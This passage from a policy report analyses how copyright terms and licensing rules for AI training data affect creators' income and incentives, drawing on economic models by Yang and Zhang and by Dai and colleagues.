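Carrier and Slater expect licensing to bring individual creators almost nothing. Stability AI, which trained an image model on more than two billion pictures, was worth about $1 billion when the model became popular, so even giving artists the whole company would have paid them only about 50 cents a picture. Books are much longer and far fewer, so their authors could do better. Suppose a developer pays the novelist $2,500 for each title, including the two in three that fail. She then gets $7,500 for every success, a quarter of the $30,000 she needs once AI has cut her costs. Flat payments help most with books that don't sell, and extra years of copyright don't help with those at all.

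### How creators have reacted

A shorter term or free training would do little good if people stopped publishing work that developers can use. Peukert's estimate of a 21% fall in new works comes from the photo-sharing site Unsplash, which in 2020 released 25,000 of its users' pictures for AI research, including commercial research. Photographers whose pictures were released left the site more often than others and uploaded less, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. These photographers had already agreed to let anyone use their pictures for free, so lost copyright income hardly explains their reaction. Many may have objected to training or feared that the models would replace them.

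More website owners are also blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence of a sharp rise in the number of sites doing this from the middle of 2023. A block usually covers everything on a site, whatever its age, and has no expiry date. If a magazine blocks crawlers, AI companies can't collect its articles from 1995 even after their copyright ends, unless someone else has a copy. In the EU, such a block can also count as a legal opt-out.

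In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) point to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Its traffic fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. In a study that Dai and colleagues cite, Maria del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors estimated that activity fell about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Stack Overflow's text is openly licensed from the day someone posts it, so its copyright hardly matters. People stopped asking questions there because a chatbot answers faster, and changing the copyright term would not bring them back. Dai and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from the publishers whose pages they summarised.

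### When paying for data helps

Yang and Zhang model when developers should pay for training data and when they should get it free. The model has two periods. Creators differ in skill, and each chooses to make a work alone, make one with AI, or make nothing. Only good works sell, and of those, only the human-made ones can improve the AI. Between the periods, the AI company acquires data and trains a better AI. Competition keeps the company's profit at zero. In the numerical version, halving the gap between the AI and perfection always takes the same amount of data.

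The chance that an unaided work is good equals the creator's skill, from 0 to 1. With AI, the chance is 60% of the model's quality plus 40% of the creator's skill. Suppose a good human work earns 0.6 from readers and costs 0.3 to make, while a good AI-assisted work earns 60% as much and costs 0.05. The table shows what creators do in the first period if the AI service is free. "Paid" means that the company buys every good human work for 0.2, a third of what it earns from readers. (The first four numbers are Yang and Zhang's; the results below are a new calculation.)

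| Quality of the AI model | Training data | Creators working without AI, per 100 | Good human works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 50 | 38 |
| 0.4 | Free | 26 | 23 |
| 0.4 | Paid | 49 | 37 |
| 0.8 | Free | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | Paid | 36 | 29 |

As the model improves, more people switch to it and the supply of good new human work dwindles. This doesn't hold back the next model if there is plenty of unused old data, as Yang and Zhang suggest there is for video generation. They prove that free training then gives the best model, the highest creator income in the second period and the greatest total welfare. If developers have used up the old data, as they may have with text, the next model depends on new human work, and a moderate payment to creators is best. If the payment is too high, the company buys nothing, and creators are no better off than if training were free.

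In this model, a shorter term increases the supply of old training data, but only data that developers have not already used counts. Anthropic and Meta have already trained on large libraries of copyrighted books, so 23 million newly free books would add much less to their models than to a newcomer's. So a shorter term probably can't move the leading companies from scarce to abundant training data.

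The best payment also depends on whether AI works get copyright. When new data is scarce, free training works well only if AI output has little protection, because protection draws creators away from human work. Free training therefore suits American law, which denies copyright to purely machine-made works, better than Chinese law, under which courts have protected some AI-made images. Yang and Zhang still find that free training does much worse than the best combination of rules.

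Their model leaves out the harm that this report's novelist fears most. They assume that AI outputs usually don't replace the particular works the AI was trained on, and that the AI company has no market power. Paying creators can also help build an AI that competes better with them, as *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues.

### One buyer, and writers who sound alike

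Dai and colleagues make the opposite assumption about market power, that a single AI company sets the price for training data, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion about licensing. In their model, each work is an imperfect guide to the best answer to a user's question. Some errors are the creator's own, and the creator can reduce them with effort. Many creators share other errors because they follow the same conventions or prejudices.

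Suppose each hour an original writer works is worth $100 to the company, and her first hour costs her $10, her second $20, and so on. Ten hours would be best for society. But the company has to pay the same rate for every hour, and to get *n* hours it must pay $10*n* an hour. Its profit is therefore 100*n* − 10*n*², which is highest at five hours, half the best amount.

When writers resemble each other, their effort falls less far below the level that would be best for society. The first account of an event is valuable and the twentieth adds almost nothing, so even the best outcome requires little effort from each writer. If the company buys less, another hour of writing soon becomes valuable again, and with a large group of similar writers the company ends up buying about 79% of the best amount. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall in original writers' effort the "originality penalty",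 a term that does not refer to a lower hourly rate.

The problem grows over time, because writers who follow convention lean more heavily on AI as it improves, and their work becomes more alike. If the company can't tell original work from the rest, it pays one price for both, and original writers may leave. The model then reaches a ceiling however much conventional text it buys. Set the ceiling at 1 when writers ignore AI. It falls to about 0.62 when their shared errors grow moderately with the model's quality, and to 0.39 when they grow four times as fast. (These values come from putting simple numbers into the formula in the paper.)

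Until 2037, every book freed by a 14-year term would predate ChatGPT and so contain almost no machine-written text, which is an advantage in training data. But those books would become dated, and AI models need new original work to stay current.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for creators as a group and pays each according to how much her work contributes. This resembles the collecting societies that already license music, but gives more weight to originality. They assume the intermediary knows each work's contribution, which in practice is very hard to measure.

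The paper's case against free training relies on a model in which creators earn money only from the AI company, so they make no effort if training is free. This assumption weakens the case, because a novelist also sells books to readers and would go on writing as long as imitations left her enough of that income. The finding about licensing is more useful, because it implies that a long exclusive right over training would not by itself secure a fair price. A few large companies buy most training data, so the real market probably lies between one buyer and perfect competition.

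### Three ways to free the data

The designs differ mainly in how long developers wait for a work. The table shows the estimated share of a work's training value left when the wait ends, under two assumptions about how fast that value halves. It also shows the share of all books that would still need permission at any moment, calculated with the same formula as before. The table applies where training requires permission.

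| Rule | Books still needing permission | Value left, halving every 4 years | Value left, halving every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present term | 81% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Copyright lasts 14 years | 24% | 9% | 38% |
| Broad right covering training lasts 7 years | 13% | 30% | 62% |
| Training free after 5 years | 9% | 42% | 71% |
| Training free after 2 years | 4% | 71% | 87% |

A 14-year term would help libraries and open datasets most, since anyone could republish books whose copyright had expired as well as train on them. It would help developers who need recent text only a little, and a 28-year term would help them even less. Neither term would reduce the supply of new writing much, since the later years of a copyright add little to the incentive to write.

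A seven-year broad right would hold back only about an eighth of all books from training, but those books contain the most information about the present. Developers would gain greatly if it replaced a requirement to ask permission for 110 years. In Japan, or in the United States if Alsup's view prevails, it would be a new restriction, and the argument for it would be that it stops imitations and keeps authors writing.

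Letting developers train on a work for free after a fixed delay, with the rest of copyright unchanged, fits Yang and Zhang's results best. Developers would pay to train only on newer work, where payment can affect what people create. If a work's training value halves every four years, an owner who controls training for the first five years keeps 58% of that value. The EU could adopt this by making each opt-out from training expire. Copyright treaties are a smaller obstacle to this change than to a shorter term, since Japan and the EU already allow much training from a work's first day.

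A delay, like any rule about training alone, would not stop imitations. Sites that block crawlers could also keep their old pages out of reach after the delay ended. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving the right only to owners who deposit a copy with a public library, which would release the text for training when the period ended. Like a registered right against imitations, this right would probably need a law separate from copyright. Authors would also need to sell it as a group, or the few companies that buy training data could still pay the most original authors too little.
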